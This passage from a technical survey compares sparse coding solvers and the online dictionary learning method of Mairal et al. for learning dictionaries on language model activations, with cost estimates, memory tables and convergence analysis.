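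Both methods multiply by the full dictionary once per step, which takes $dm$ multiplications, so a code takes about $k\,dm$. The refitting in OMP adds little computation. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2008), in *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, avoid inverting a new matrix at each step by keeping a triangular factor of $D_S^\top D_S$, known as a Cholesky factor, and adding one row to it for each new atom. By their operation counts, everything in OMP other than the $k$ dictionary products adds less than 0.1 percent in the worked example.

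The steps for one activation have to run in order, because each pick depends on the residual left by the previous one. But activations are independent of each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can run each step on a whole batch at once, computing $D^\top r$ for every activation in a single large matrix product. Lubonja, Præsius and Tran (2024) implemented OMP this way in *Efficient batched CPU/GPU implementation of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Python*. In one test, with 1,207 face images, 1,207 atoms and $k = 30$, their faster algorithm took 0.11 seconds on a GPU and 1.2 seconds on a CPU.

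Finding the largest entry suits the GPU less well and took 5 to 25 percent of its time. Even with batches of 100 vectors, the largest problem that fit in memory had 2,048 dimensions, 16,384 atoms and $k = 512$. If the solver stops at a target error instead of a fixed $k$, the activations in a batch finish at different times. The program must then either remove the finished ones, which means moving a lot of data, or keep them in the batch.

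### LARS and the trouble with correlated atoms

Statisticians know the L1-penalised problem with a fixed dictionary as the Lasso. The simplest way to solve it is coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time while holding the others fixed:

$$a_j \leftarrow S_\lambda(a_j + d_j^\top r), \qquad S_\lambda(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\max(|z| - \lambda, 0).$$

The function $S_\lambda$, called soft thresholding, moves a number toward zero by $\lambda$ and returns zero if the number is smaller than that.

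Mairal and colleagues found coordinate descent very efficient when the atoms have low correlation, but much slower on learned dictionaries, whose atoms are generally highly correlated. If two atoms with inner product $\rho$ both belong in the code, then, ignoring the penalty, each update of one coefficient compensates for the current error in the other, and one sweep over the pair multiplies the remaining error by $\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a single sweep removes 99 percent of the error. With $\rho = 0.99$, it removes 2 percent, and cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 115 sweeps.

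This led Mairal and colleagues to use LARS instead, a method that computes the exact solution for every value of $\lambda$ from the largest downward. It relies on a property of the Lasso solution: every atom in use has an inner product of exactly $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$ with the residual, and every other atom has one no larger than $\lambda$ in size. If $S$ is the set of atoms in use and $s$ holds the signs of their coefficients, the solution is

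$$a_S = (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}(D_S^\top x - \lambda s).$$

As long as $S$ stays the same, the coefficients change along a straight line as $\lambda$ falls, so LARS only has to find the values of $\lambda$ at which $S$ changes. Let $w = (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} s$. Lowering $\lambda$ by $\gamma$ adds $\gamma w$ to the coefficients and changes the inner product of an unused atom from $c_j$ to $c_j - \gamma u_j$, where $u_j = d_j^\top D_S w$. LARS takes the smallest positive $\gamma$ at which one of two things happens:

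- $|c_j - \gamma u_j|$ reaches $\lambda - \gamma$ for some unused atom, which then joins $S$.
- A coefficient in use reaches zero, and its atom leaves $S$.

For $x = (1, 1)$, LARS begins at $\lambda = 1.4$, where $d_3$ joins the active set. At $\lambda = 0.4$ the coefficient of $d_3$ has grown to 1 and $d_1$ joins. From then on both coefficients grow by 0.625 for each unit that $\lambda$ falls. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the code is $(0.1875, 0, 1.1875)$, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero it approaches $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$.

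Unlike the greedy methods, LARS can drop an atom it chose earlier. Mairal and colleagues report that it was more accurate than soft-thresholding methods and at least as fast, and that it needed no arbitrary stopping rule. Computing a code with $k$ nonzeros takes on the order of $k\,dm + k^2 m$ operations, similar to OMP, provided that LARS drops few atoms along the way, since each removal adds a step. LARS is harder to batch on a GPU than matching pursuit with a fixed $k$, because a fixed $\lambda$ gives different activations different numbers of nonzeros, and their sets of atoms grow and shrink at different steps.

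### ISTA and FISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves the same Lasso problem without keeping track of a set of atoms. Each iteration moves all the coefficients a short way in the direction that reduces the squared error, then applies soft thresholding:

$$a \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(a + \eta D^\top (x - Da)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ must be small enough for the method to converge, and the usual choice is $1/L$, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. $L$ is large for an overcomplete dictionary because $D^\top D$ has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues and they sum to $m$, so $L$ is at least $m/d$. In the worked example, $L$ is at least 57, so $\eta$ is at most about 0.018.

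ISTA can be slow even on the three-atom example, where $L = 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$. For $x = (1.2, 1.6)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution is $(0, 0, 1.9)$. The first iteration gives $(0.55, 0.75, 0.95)$, and the second gives $(0.54, 0.745, 0.96)$. The reconstruction is already close to $x$ by then, so further progress comes only from the penalty, which moves weight from $d_1$ and $d_2$ to $d_3$ at about 0.01 per iteration. ISTA needs more than 90 iterations to bring the coefficients of $d_1$ and $d_2$ to zero. Matching pursuit picks $d_3$ and finishes in one step.

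FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, speeds this up by adding momentum. It applies the ISTA step at a point $z$ that lies beyond the latest code, in the direction of the last change. Starting from $t_1 = 1$ and $z^{(1)} = a^{(0)} = 0$, each iteration computes

$$a^{(i)} = S_{\eta\lambda}\big(z^{(i)} + \eta D^\top (x - Dz^{(i)})\big), \qquad t_{i+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sqrt{1 + 4t_i^2}\Big),$$

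$$z^{(i+1)} = a^{(i)} + \frac{t_i - 1}{t_{i+1}}\big(a^{(i)} - a^{(i-1)}\big).$$

After $i$ iterations, the worst-case gap between the objective and its minimum is proportional to $1/i$ for ISTA and $1/i^2$ for FISTA, and both use almost the same amount of compute per iteration.

Of these solvers, ISTA and FISTA suit a GPU best because they apply the same operations to every activation. Each iteration consists of two matrix products and an elementwise threshold, with no search for a maximum and no small linear systems to solve. But they need many iterations, and each one takes a product with $D$ and another with $D^\top$, or $2dm$ multiplications. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA separately for every activation from Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 atoms, so the method is practical at that size, but the dictionary in the worked example is eight times larger.

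### What the solvers cost on the worked example

One pass through an SAE encoder requires a matrix-vector product with $dm = 2{,}304 \times 131{,}072$, or about $3 \times 10^8$, multiplications per activation. Matching pursuit without any shortcut takes 40 such products, or about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ multiplications. A hundred iterations of FISTA with dense products take 200 products, or about $6 \times 10^{10}$ multiplications.

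We convert these counts into time by assuming hardware that performs $10^{14}$ multiplications a second. This is consistent with the Gemma Scope training speed given earlier, 45 milliseconds for a batch of 4,096 activations. If a training step takes about five dense products of size $dm$ per activation (two for the forward pass and three for the gradients), the eight chips together performed about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ multiplications a second.

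At the assumed rate, encoding 8 billion activations takes about 7 hours with encoder passes, 11 days with matching pursuit, and 56 days with FISTA. These times cover computing each code once and exclude the dictionary update. FISTA's time assumes 100 iterations, which may be too few for highly correlated atoms. More hardware shortens all three times by the same factor, since activations are independent.

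### The Gram-matrix shortcut

Most of the work in matching pursuit is redundant. Each step changes the residual by a multiple of a single atom, yet the method then recomputes the inner products with all $m$ atoms from scratch. Multiplying the residual update by $D^\top$ gives

$$D^\top r_{\text{new}} = D^\top r - c_j\, D^\top d_j, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c_{\text{new}} = c - c_j\, g_j,$$

where $g_j$ is column $j$ of the Gram matrix $G = D^\top D$, the table of inner products between all pairs of atoms. Once $G$ is available, a step needs only $m$ multiplications instead of $dm$, and the solver never has to compute the residual. In the three-atom example with $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, the inner products are $(1.2, 1.6, 2)$ and the column for $d_3$ is $(0.6, 0.8, 1)$. Subtracting twice that column leaves zeros everywhere, so the code is complete.

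Each activation then starts with one full product, $D^\top x$, and needs $km$ further multiplications for its 40 steps. The product takes as much computation as an encoder pass, and the 40 steps add only $k/d$ of that, or 1.7 percent.

OMP benefits in the same way. Rubinstein and colleagues rewrite its inner products as

$$c = c_0 - G_S\, (G_{S,S})^{-1} c_{0,S}, \qquad c_0 = D^\top x,$$

where $G_S$ holds the columns of $G$ for the chosen atoms, and $G_{S,S}$ and $c_{0,S}$ keep only the rows for those atoms. By their operation counts, a code in the worked example then costs about 1.4 encoder passes instead of 40. For LARS, the counts of Mairal and colleagues give one product of size $dm$ plus a term of order $k^2 m$, or between one and two passes. Since the shortcut skips the residual, a solver that stops at a target error needs another way to track it, and Rubinstein and colleagues derived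 a formula that does so at negligible cost.

FISTA benefits less from using $G$. One multiplication by $G$ takes $m$ multiply-adds per nonzero in $z$, while the two products it replaces take $2dm$, so it saves computation only when $z$ has fewer than $2d = 4{,}608$ nonzeros. The final code is well below this limit, but the codes in early iterations may not be.

However, computing $G$ itself takes $dm^2$ multiplications, or about $4 \times 10^{13}$ in the worked example. For a fixed dictionary, this is done only once, so it becomes a negligible part of the total computation as the number of activations grows. In a small case with 256 dimensions, 512 atoms and $k = 8$, Rubinstein and colleagues calculated that OMP with the shortcut takes about three times as much computation for ten signals, about half as much for a hundred, and one-seventh as much for 100,000.

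Dictionary learning keeps changing the dictionary, however, and $G$ changes with it. If the dictionary changes after every batch of $B$ activations, the cost of $G$ relative to the encoder passes for that batch is

$$\frac{dm^2}{B\,dm} = \frac{m}{B}.$$

For 131,072 atoms, this overhead equals 2 encoder passes per activation at a batch size of $B = 65{,}536$ and 32 at $B = 4{,}096$, the batch size used in the Gemma Scope timing.

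| Method | Encoder passes per activation | Time for 8 billion activations |
|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 1 | 7 hours |
| Matching pursuit with Gram matrix, $B = 65{,}536$ | 3 | 20 hours |
| Matching pursuit with Gram matrix, $B = 4{,}096$ | 33 | 9 days |
| Matching pursuit without Gram matrix | 40 | 11 days |
| FISTA, 100 dense iterations | 200 | 56 days |

At $B = 4{,}096$ the shortcut saves almost no computation. Computing one column of $G$ takes $dm$ operations, the same as an ordinary matching pursuit step, so the shortcut saves work only by reusing columns. A batch uses $kB$ columns, and unless $kB$ is well above $m$, each column is reused too rarely to make up for the work of computing it. Since $G$ is symmetric, a program can compute only half of it, which reduces the overhead to 1 and 16 passes but does not change how the overhead grows.

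The shortcut therefore favours a method that makes a few updates from large batches over one that makes many updates from small batches. Processing 8 billion activations takes nearly 2 million dictionary updates with batches of 4,096, but about 122,000 with batches of 65,536. Valentin and colleagues, whose method relies on this shortcut, used batches of 65,536 activations and dictionaries of 4,096 or 16,384 atoms, so the overhead was a sixteenth or a quarter of an encoder pass. They also computed the two large products, $D^\top D$ and $D^\top x$ for the whole batch, on a GPU and ran the sequential steps on CPUs, where sparse coding typically took less than a millisecond per activation.

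Memory is the other constraint. At 32-bit precision, $G$ takes 69 gigabytes for 131,072 atoms, 57 times as much as the dictionary. The inner products for a batch of 65,536 activations take another 34 gigabytes, although a program can process the batch in smaller pieces that share the same $G$. The faster of the two OMP algorithms by Lubonja and colleagues stores $km$ numbers for each activation, or 86 gigabytes for a batch of 4,096.

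Both the memory for $G$ and the time to compute it grow with the square of $m$. At 1,048,576 atoms, the widest size in Gemma Scope, $G$ would occupy 4.4 terabytes. Keeping the overhead at two encoder passes would require batches of more than half a million activations.

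## Updating the dictionary from a stream with the method of Mairal et al. (2009)

Classical methods use the codes to improve the dictionary, but they differ in how much data they read before each improvement. K-SVD and the other batch methods read all of it first, so in the worked example they improve the dictionary only once per 19-hour pass. Computing the codes can take less time than reading the activations, because the dictionary stays fixed for the whole pass and a single Gram matrix serves all 8 billion activations. But the early passes are wasteful, because the method solves for 8 billion codes with a dictionary barely better than its starting point.

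Mairal and colleagues add a statistical reason for avoiding full passes, which they take from work by Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet. The training set is only a sample of the data a researcher cares about, so it makes little sense to minimise the error on it to high precision when a rougher solution can do just as well on new data. Their method therefore updates the dictionary after each activation or small batch and then discards the data.

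### The online algorithm

The method keeps three matrices in memory. One is the dictionary $D$. The other two are running sums that start at zero, $\mathbf{A}$ with $m$ rows and $m$ columns, and $\mathbf{B}$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns (in bold, because plain $B$ is the batch size). Iteration $t$ has four steps:

1. Draw an activation $x_t$ at random.
2. Solve for its code $a_t$ on the current dictionary, with the L1 penalty. Mairal and colleagues use LARS.
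3. Update the running sums: $\mathbf{A} \leftarrow \mathbf{A} + a_t a_t^\top$ and $\mathbf{B} \leftarrow \mathbf{B} + x_t a_t^\top$.
4. Go through the atoms in order and update each one:

$$u_j = d_j + \frac{1}{\mathbf{A}_{jj}}\big(\mathbf{B}_j - D\mathbf{A}_j\big), \qquad d_j \leftarrow \frac{u_j}{\max(1, \lVert u_j \rVert_2)},$$

where $\mathbf{A}_j$ and $\mathbf{B}_j$ are the $j$-th columns of the two sums.

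The entry of $\mathbf{A}$ for atoms $j$ and $l$ adds up the products of their coefficients, so it is nonzero only if some code has used both atoms. Column $j$ of $\mathbf{B}$ adds up the activations, each multiplied by its coefficient for atom $j$. Writing the update as a sum over past activations shows what it computes:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\big(x_i - \sum_{l \ne j} a_{il}\, d_l\big)}{\sum_i a_{ij}^2},$$

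where $a_{ij}$ is the coefficient of atom $j$ in the code of activation $i$. The bracket is the part of activation $i$ that the other atoms leave unexplained, and $u_j$ is the least-squares fit of a single direction to all those remainders. If $u_j$ is longer than one, the method scales it back to length one.

A case with two atoms shows one iteration. Suppose the dictionary starts with $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$, the first activation is $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the code may use only one atom. (A limit of one nonzero keeps the arithmetic simpler than the L1 penalty would.) The solver picks $d_2$ with coefficient 1.6. The sums become $\mathbf{A}_{22} = 1.6^2 = 2.56$ and $\mathbf{B}_2 = 1.6 \times (1.2, 1.6) = (1.92, 2.56)$, and all their other entries stay at zero. The update gives

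$$u_2 = (0, 1) + \frac{(1.92, 2.56) - (0, 2.56)}{2.56} = (0.75, 1),$$

which has length 1.25, so the new atom is $(0.6, 0.8)$. That is exactly the direction of the activation. The atom $d_1$ has $\mathbf{A}_{11} = 0$, so its update would divide by zero, and the method has to leave it alone or replace it.

In practice the method draws a batch of activations, computes their codes with the same dictionary, adds their average contribution to the sums, and sweeps through the atoms once. In their conference paper, Mairal and colleagues found that batches made the method at least ten times faster than single samples. One sweep per batch was enough in their experiments because the dictionary changes little between iterations, so each sweep starts close to the solution.

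### The surrogate function, and why there is no learning rate

The sweep in step 4 reduces a function of the dictionary that Mairal and colleagues call a surrogate:

$$\hat f_t(D) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i - D a_i\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\Big).$$

The surrogate has the same form as the ordinary objective, but it keeps each code $a_i$ as the solver computed it when activation $i$ arrived, instead of using the best code for the current dictionary. Replacing an old code with the best one cannot raise the loss, so the surrogate is never below the true average loss. In the example, the surrogate uses the old coefficient of 1.6 with the new atom $(0.6, 0.8)$, which leaves an error of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4^2 = 0.08$. Recomputing the code would give a coefficient of 2 and no error.

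Fixing the codes makes the surrogate easy to store and minimise. Expanding the square gives

$$\hat f_t(D) = \frac{1}{t}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(D^\top D\,\mathbf{A}) - \mathrm{Tr}(D^\top \mathbf{B})\Big) + \text{terms without } D,$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The past activations and codes affect the dictionary only through $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$, so the memory the method needs does not depend on $N$.

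Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the dictionary with the gradient from the current batch, multiplied by a learning rate. If the learning rate is too large, the loss fluctuates or grows, and if it is too small, training is slow. The online method needs no learning rate because its surrogate is quadratic in each atom, with curvature $\mathbf{A}_{jj}$ in every direction, so one formula gives the exact minimum for that atom with the others held fixed. The update in step 4 is a gradient step of size $1/\mathbf{A}_{jj}$, which shrinks as an atom accumulates uses. If their coefficients are similar in size, an atom that fires on one token in 100,000 has a step size about a hundred times larger than one that fires on one token in 1,000, whereas SGD with a single learning rate uses the same step size for both.

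This is close to what second-order methods do. Such a method replaces the learning rate with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Mairal and colleagues show the connection on a simplified problem in which the codes do not depend on the dictionary and the atoms can have any length. The exact minimiser of the surrogate then follows the rule

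$$D_t = D_{t-1} + (x_t - D_{t-1}a_t)\,a_t^\top \mathbf{A}_t^{-1},$$

which is second-order SGD, because $\mathbf{A}_t/t$ converges to the Hessian of the simplified problem. The real method never inverts $\mathbf{A}$. A batch method by Lee and colleagues from 2007 does invert an $m$ by $m$ matrix at each step of its dictionary update, which Mairal and colleagues considered impractical online. An inversion takes on the order of $m^3$ operations, and a sweep takes $dm^2$, which is 57 times fewer in the worked example.

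### What the convergence theorem covers

Mairal and colleagues proved that the dictionary converges to the set of stationary points of the expected loss. At a stationary point, no small change to the dictionary lowers the loss to first order. The loss there can still be higher than the global minimum, which no known method can find in general for this problem.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to work out how many activations are needed. It also doesn't establish that the dictionary converges. The proof shows that the change per iteration shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but the sum of $1/t$ over all $t$ is infinite, so the changes can still add up to a large drift. The theorem covers the L1 penalty and one activation per iteration, with sweeps repeated until convergence. There is no such result for a hard limit on the number of nonzeros. *Stochastic Subsampling for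 Factorizing Huge Matrices* (Mensch et al., 2017) later extended the proof to a single sweep per iteration, under slightly stronger assumptions.

The theorem relies on three assumptions, which Mairal and colleagues consider reasonable for images. At least two of them are harder to justify for language model activations.

The convergence guarantee in Mairal et al. (2009) assumes that the data lie in a bounded region. Language model activations meet this assumption because a finite vocabulary and a finite context length allow only finitely many of them. But the bound may be very loose, because some activations have far larger norms than the rest, and a loose bound makes the guarantee weaker in practice.

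The convergence proof assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{A}_t/t$ stays above some positive constant $\kappa_1$. Mairal and colleagues report that this holds on images after a few iterations if the initial dictionary is reasonable. The smallest eigenvalue is never larger than the smallest diagonal entry, and the $j$-th diagonal entry is the average of atom $j$'s squared coefficient over all activations. An atom that is never used has an entry of zero, which violates the assumption. An atom that fires once in 10 million tokens has an entry of $10^{-7}$ times its typical squared coefficient. The proof bounds the dictionary's change per iteration by a quantity divided by $\kappa_1$, so such an atom makes the bound about ten million times looser than if every atom were always in use.

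Mairal and colleagues point out that a small penalty on the squared length of the atoms enforces this assumption by adding $\kappa_1$ to every diagonal entry. If an atom never appears alongside others and its diagonal entry is $s$, the penalty multiplies its update by about $s/(s + \kappa_1)$. A value of $\kappa_1$ that is negligible for common atoms can therefore shrink the rarest ones almost to zero.

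The third assumption ensures that each activation has a unique code. It concerns the atoms whose inner product with the residual has absolute value exactly $\lambda$. The smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix must stay above a positive constant for every activation and every dictionary that the algorithm visits. If two of these atoms have inner product $\rho$, the smallest eigenvalue is at most $1 - \rho$, and for exact duplicates it is zero. The near-duplicate atoms that Valentin and colleagues found could violate this assumption, though those atoms came from K-SVD, and the online method may behave differently. A squared penalty on the coefficients also fixes this problem, but it changes the objective slightly and tends to spread a coefficient across similar atoms.

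### The 2009 experiments

Mairal and colleagues tested the method on 1.25 million image patches, using one million for training and the rest for testing. They used three setups: black-and-white patches with $d = 64$ and 256 atoms, colour patches with $d = 432$ and 512 atoms, and larger black-and-white patches with $d = 256$ and 1,024 atoms. The codes had about ten nonzeros in the conference paper. For each method, they plotted the loss on the test patches against computation time on a single processor core.

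To compare online with batch learning, Mairal et al. (2009) ran the same program in batch mode on 10,000, 100,000 and all one million patches. The online version reached a lower loss sooner at every training set size and level of precision. The batch runs on small subsets were fast but stopped at a worse loss, and the run on the full set was slow to start. The comparison is good evidence for online updates in general, because the two versions shared all their code and differed only in how often they updated the dictionary.

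The comparison with SGD was much closer. Both methods solved for each code with LARS, so they differed only in how they updated the dictionary. In the conference paper, Mairal and colleagues tuned SGD's batch size and learning rate. Larger learning rates gave a better final loss but took longer to reach it. The online method did better at high precision on the task with 1,024 atoms, but they concluded that SGD can generally be tuned to perform about as well for a given dataset and precision.

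The longer paper improved both methods. SGD got a learning rate of the form $a/(t + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the dataset. With well-chosen constants, it matched the online method on all three tasks, though some poorer choices were slower at the start or slightly worse at the end. The online method got a parameter $\rho$ that reduces the weight of old data, and its results barely changed for values between 10 and 20. In these experiments, $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ therefore helped mainly by avoiding a search for a good learning rate. With that search, SGD could learn a dictionary of similar quality without $\mathbf{A}$, at least for images and up to 1,024 atoms.

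Different random initialisations led to almost the same loss, which eases concern about local minima. However, two dictionaries with equal loss can contain different atoms, which is a problem for interpretability if researchers want to treat atoms as features of the model.

The largest run, on the damaged photograph, made two passes through its 7 million patches in about 500 seconds, or 28,000 patches per second. At that speed, 8 billion patches would take a little over three days, so the number of samples was already manageable in 2009 for a dictionary of 256 atoms. The dictionary of an SAE with 131,072 atoms and 2,304-dimensional activations is about 2,700 times larger than that, and $\mathbf{A}$ would be 262,144 times larger.

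### How the running sums grow with the number of atoms

The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ has the same size as the dictionary, so it adds little to the memory that any method needs. The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ is $m/d$ times the size of the dictionary. This ratio was between 1 and 4 in the image experiments, and it is 57 in the worked example. The table uses 32-bit numbers, and its last column gives the average number of contributions that each entry of $\mathbf{A}$ receives from 8 billion codes.

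| Atoms $m$ | $D$ or $\mathbf{B}$, with $d = 2{,}304$ | $\mathbf{A}$ | Contributions per entry of $\mathbf{A}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 9 MB | 4 MB | 12 million |
| 131,072 | 1.2 GB | 69 GB | 750 |
| 524,288 | 4.8 GB | 1.1 TB | 47 |
| 16.8 million | 155 GB | 1.1 PB | 0.05 |

At 131,072 atoms, $\mathbf{A}$ fits on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a solver that uses the Gram matrix needs another 69 gigabytes. At 524,288 atoms, $\mathbf{A}$ alone takes 14 such GPUs, which is expensive but possible. At 16.8 million atoms, about the size of OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4, $\mathbf{A}$ would take about 14,000. Since $\mathbf{A}$ is symmetric, storing only half of it would halve these numbers.

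Adding a code with 40 nonzeros to the sums changes 1,600 entries of $\mathbf{A}$ and 92,160 entries of $\mathbf{B}$, which is 0.03 percent of the work in one encoder pass. The sweep over the atoms takes far more. Updating one atom requires the product $D\mathbf{A}_j$, which takes $dm$ multiplications, so a full sweep takes $dm^2$. In the worked example, that is $4 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications, the same as computing the Gram matrix, and takes about 0.4 seconds at the assumed $10^{14}$ multiplications per second. With batches of 4,096, the sweeps for 8 billion activations take nine days.

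Larger batches reduce this in proportion. Mensch and colleagues report that the best batch size for the online method is usually close to the number of atoms. With $B = m$, the sweep and the Gram matrix each add the equivalent of one encoder pass per activation. The product $D^\top x$ that starts each code and a little extra for the solver bring the total to between three and four passes. An SAE training step takes about five, so by operation counts alone the online method would be no slower. It would update the dictionary about 61,000 times over the 8 billion activations. The photograph run made about 27,000 updates if it used batches of 512, so 61,000 could be enough. However, a dictionary with 512 times as many atoms and many rare features may well need more.

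Each atom's update uses the new values of the atoms before it, so a sweep consists of 131,072 matrix-vector products performed one after another. Graphics processors reach their full speed on products of two large matrices, where they can reuse data they have already loaded. A matrix-vector product has to read the whole dictionary from memory. At 3 terabytes per second, this takes 0.4 milliseconds per atom and about 53 seconds per sweep, over a hundred times longer than the operation count suggests. The 61,000 sweeps would then take more than a month.

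A program can shorten the sweep by updating atoms in parallel. Two atoms that have never appeared in the same code have a zero entry in $\mathbf{A}$, so updating them at the same time doesn't change the result. The program could also update all atoms at once with a single matrix product, $D \leftarrow D - \eta(D\mathbf{A} - \mathbf{B})$. This is fast but requires a learning rate $\eta$, which the method was meant to avoid.

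Although each code has only 40 nonzeros, $\mathbf{A}$ is probably not sparse at the middle sizes in the table, so storing only its nonzero entries may not save much memory. A stream of 8 billion codes makes $8 \times 10^9 \times 40^2 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13}$ contributions to $\mathbf{A}$, or about 750 per entry at 131,072 atoms and 47 at 524,288. If the contributions were spread evenly, almost no entry would remain zero.

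Common atoms appear together millions of times, while pairs of rare atoms may never do so. If two atoms each fire independently on one token in 100,000, they appear together 0.8 times on average in 8 billion tokens, and 45 percent of such pairs never do. For atoms that fire once in 10 million tokens, practically all pairs have a zero entry unless their features are related. The memory saved by sparse storage therefore depends on the distribution of firing frequencies, which has to be measured for each model and layer. Sparse storage also needs a four-byte index for each four-byte value, so it saves memory only if more than half the entries are zero.

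At 16.8 million atoms, $\mathbf{A}$ has far more entries than contributions, so at least 95 percent of its entries would be zero. But it could still have up to $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ nonzero entries, which would take about 100 terabytes to store with their indices. Mairal and colleagues noticed that large values in $\mathbf{A}$ tend to concentrate on the diagonal when atoms are not too correlated, and otherwise in blocks that correspond to groups of correlated atoms. One could therefore discard small entries, but this approximation changes the update, so the theorem no longer applies.

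### Codes from an outdated dictionary

The running sums also include contributions from codes that the solver computed with earlier dictionaries. In the two-atom example, the first activation contributed $1.6^2 = 2.56$ to $\mathbf{A}$ when its coefficient was 1.6. With the improved atom, the coefficient would be 2 and the contribution 4, but the sum keeps 2.56. In a large dictionary, the old codes can also involve different atoms. The code for an early activation may have used a dozen poorly fitting atoms to represent something that a single atom now captures, and that code still affects the updates to all twelve.

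The theorem shows that this error eventually vanishes, because the surrogate and the true loss converge to the same value. On a finite stream the error slows learning, and Mairal et al. suggest several remedies. The most exact one, which applies when the same activation appears again, subtracts the activation's old contribution from both sums and adds the new one. This requires storing every code, which takes 2.6 terabytes in the worked example.

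A less demanding version drops contributions more than two epochs old, where an epoch is one full pass through the data. The method builds a second pair of sums alongside the main ones and swaps them in at the end of each epoch. This doubles the memory for $\mathbf{A}$ to 137 gigabytes in the worked example. It also assumes several passes, but SAE training on language models often uses each activation once, so the old codes would never be dropped. A program could reset the sums after a fixed number of activations instead, but Mairal and colleagues did not test that.

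For a single pass, the most suitable remedy is to gradually reduce the weight of old contributions. Before adding new codes, the method multiplies both sums by $(1 - 1/t)^\rho$, so the contribution from iteration $i$ has weight $(i/t)^\rho$ at iteration $t$. With $\rho = 0$, all contributions count equally. Mairal and colleagues got the best results with $\rho = 15$ on their million patches and saw no benefit from this reweighting on datasets of 100,000 patches or fewer.

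With $\rho = 15$, half of the total weight comes from the latest 4 percent of the stream, and the first half of the stream contributes less than 0.002 percent. In the worked example, the latest 4 percent is about 340 million activations. The average atom appears in about 100,000 of their codes, which should be plenty. But a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens appears only 34 times in them, compared with 800 times in the full stream. For such a feature, down-weighting old codes discards most of the evidence that the long stream was meant to provide. Keeping all the old codes also causes a problem for rare atoms, because a few early, badly fitted codes make up a larger share of their sums. The best value of $\rho$ for language models has to be found by experiment, and it may differ between common and rare atoms.

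Forgetting also affects how much storage $\mathbf{A}$ needs. If the sums covered only 100 million activations, each entry would receive on average about nine contributions at 131,072 atoms and 0.6 at 524,288, so sparse storage would become more attractive. SAE training has neither problem, because each gradient uses codes the encoder just computed from the current batch.

### Subsampling very long vectors

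Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2016), in *Dictionary Learning for Massive Matrix Factorization*, extended the online method to a much larger dataset of 2.4 million functional MRI images, or 2 terabytes. Each image measures brain activity at 200,000 points, called voxels. They wanted fewer than 1,000 atoms, and often only about 100, which they describe as "not the standard dictionary-learning setting". Their problem needs a lot of computation because $d$ is large, whereas for language models the difficulty is the size of $m$.

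At each iteration, their modification uses a mask to select a random subset of the vector's $d$ entries, on average one in $r$. The method computes the code from those entries only, and updates only the corresponding rows of the dictionary. Other iterations select other rows, so every row is eventually updated. Each iteration takes about $r$ times less work, and little information is lost if neighbouring voxels carry much the same information. With $r = 12$, the 2016 version converged in 3 and 10 hours for two settings of the penalty, while the original online method took about 30 and 100 hours.

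The 2017 version refined the method and proved that it converges. The times in the table were measured on three processor cores and show how long it took to reach a test loss within 1 percent of the final value.

| Data | $d$ | Atoms | Original online method | With subsampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, 2 TB | 200,000 | 70 | 3 h 50 min | 17 min | 13 |
| Brain scans, 2 GB | 60,000 | 70 | 6 min | 28 s | 12 |
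| Satellite-type images with 224 colour channels, 103 GB | 60,000 | 256 | 1 h 16 min | 11 min | 7 |

For a target within 0.01 percent of the final loss, the speed-up on the largest dataset fell from 13 to 3.4, because the noise from masking matters more near the end. Only the image run resembles the problem in interpretability, since the runs on brain scans made the atoms sparse and left the codes dense. In these experiments, Mensch and colleagues found SGD slower than the original online method at high precision, even with the best step size from a grid, which is less favourable to SGD than the results from 2009.

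Their measurements confirm that the sweep is the bottleneck of the original method. On the 2-terabyte dataset, the sweep took most of the time even with 70 atoms. Subsampling reduces its computation from $dm^2$ to $(d/r)m^2$, but this still grows as $m^2$, and $\mathbf{A}$ stays the same size.

*Compressed Online Dictionary Learning for Fast fMRI Decomposition* (2016) compresses each subject's brain scan along the time axis before learning starts, which reduces the data 40-fold and makes 1.92 terabytes manageable on one workstation. *Distributed rank-1 dictionary learning* (2017) describes a run with 100 atoms on a brain-scan matrix of 176 by 15,228,260. Repeating the run on a random tenth of the columns gave largely the same brain networks, with an overlap above 0.85. One would expect this with 100 atoms that each appear in a great many samples, but it is little evidence that sampling works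 for dictionaries in which many atoms are rare.

Subsampling can help only a little on language model activations. Mensch and colleagues estimate that it can bring gains up to $r \approx d/k^2$, beyond which solving for the codes takes most of the time. This limit doesn't matter for the brain images because $d$ is so large, but in the worked example $d/k^2$ is 1.4. The estimate is too low when batches are much smaller than $m$, since the sweep then takes most of the time. But the mask also has to leave enough entries to determine a code. Going by the simulations of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, that is about 650 here, which would limit $r$ to about 3.5 even for a random dictionary.

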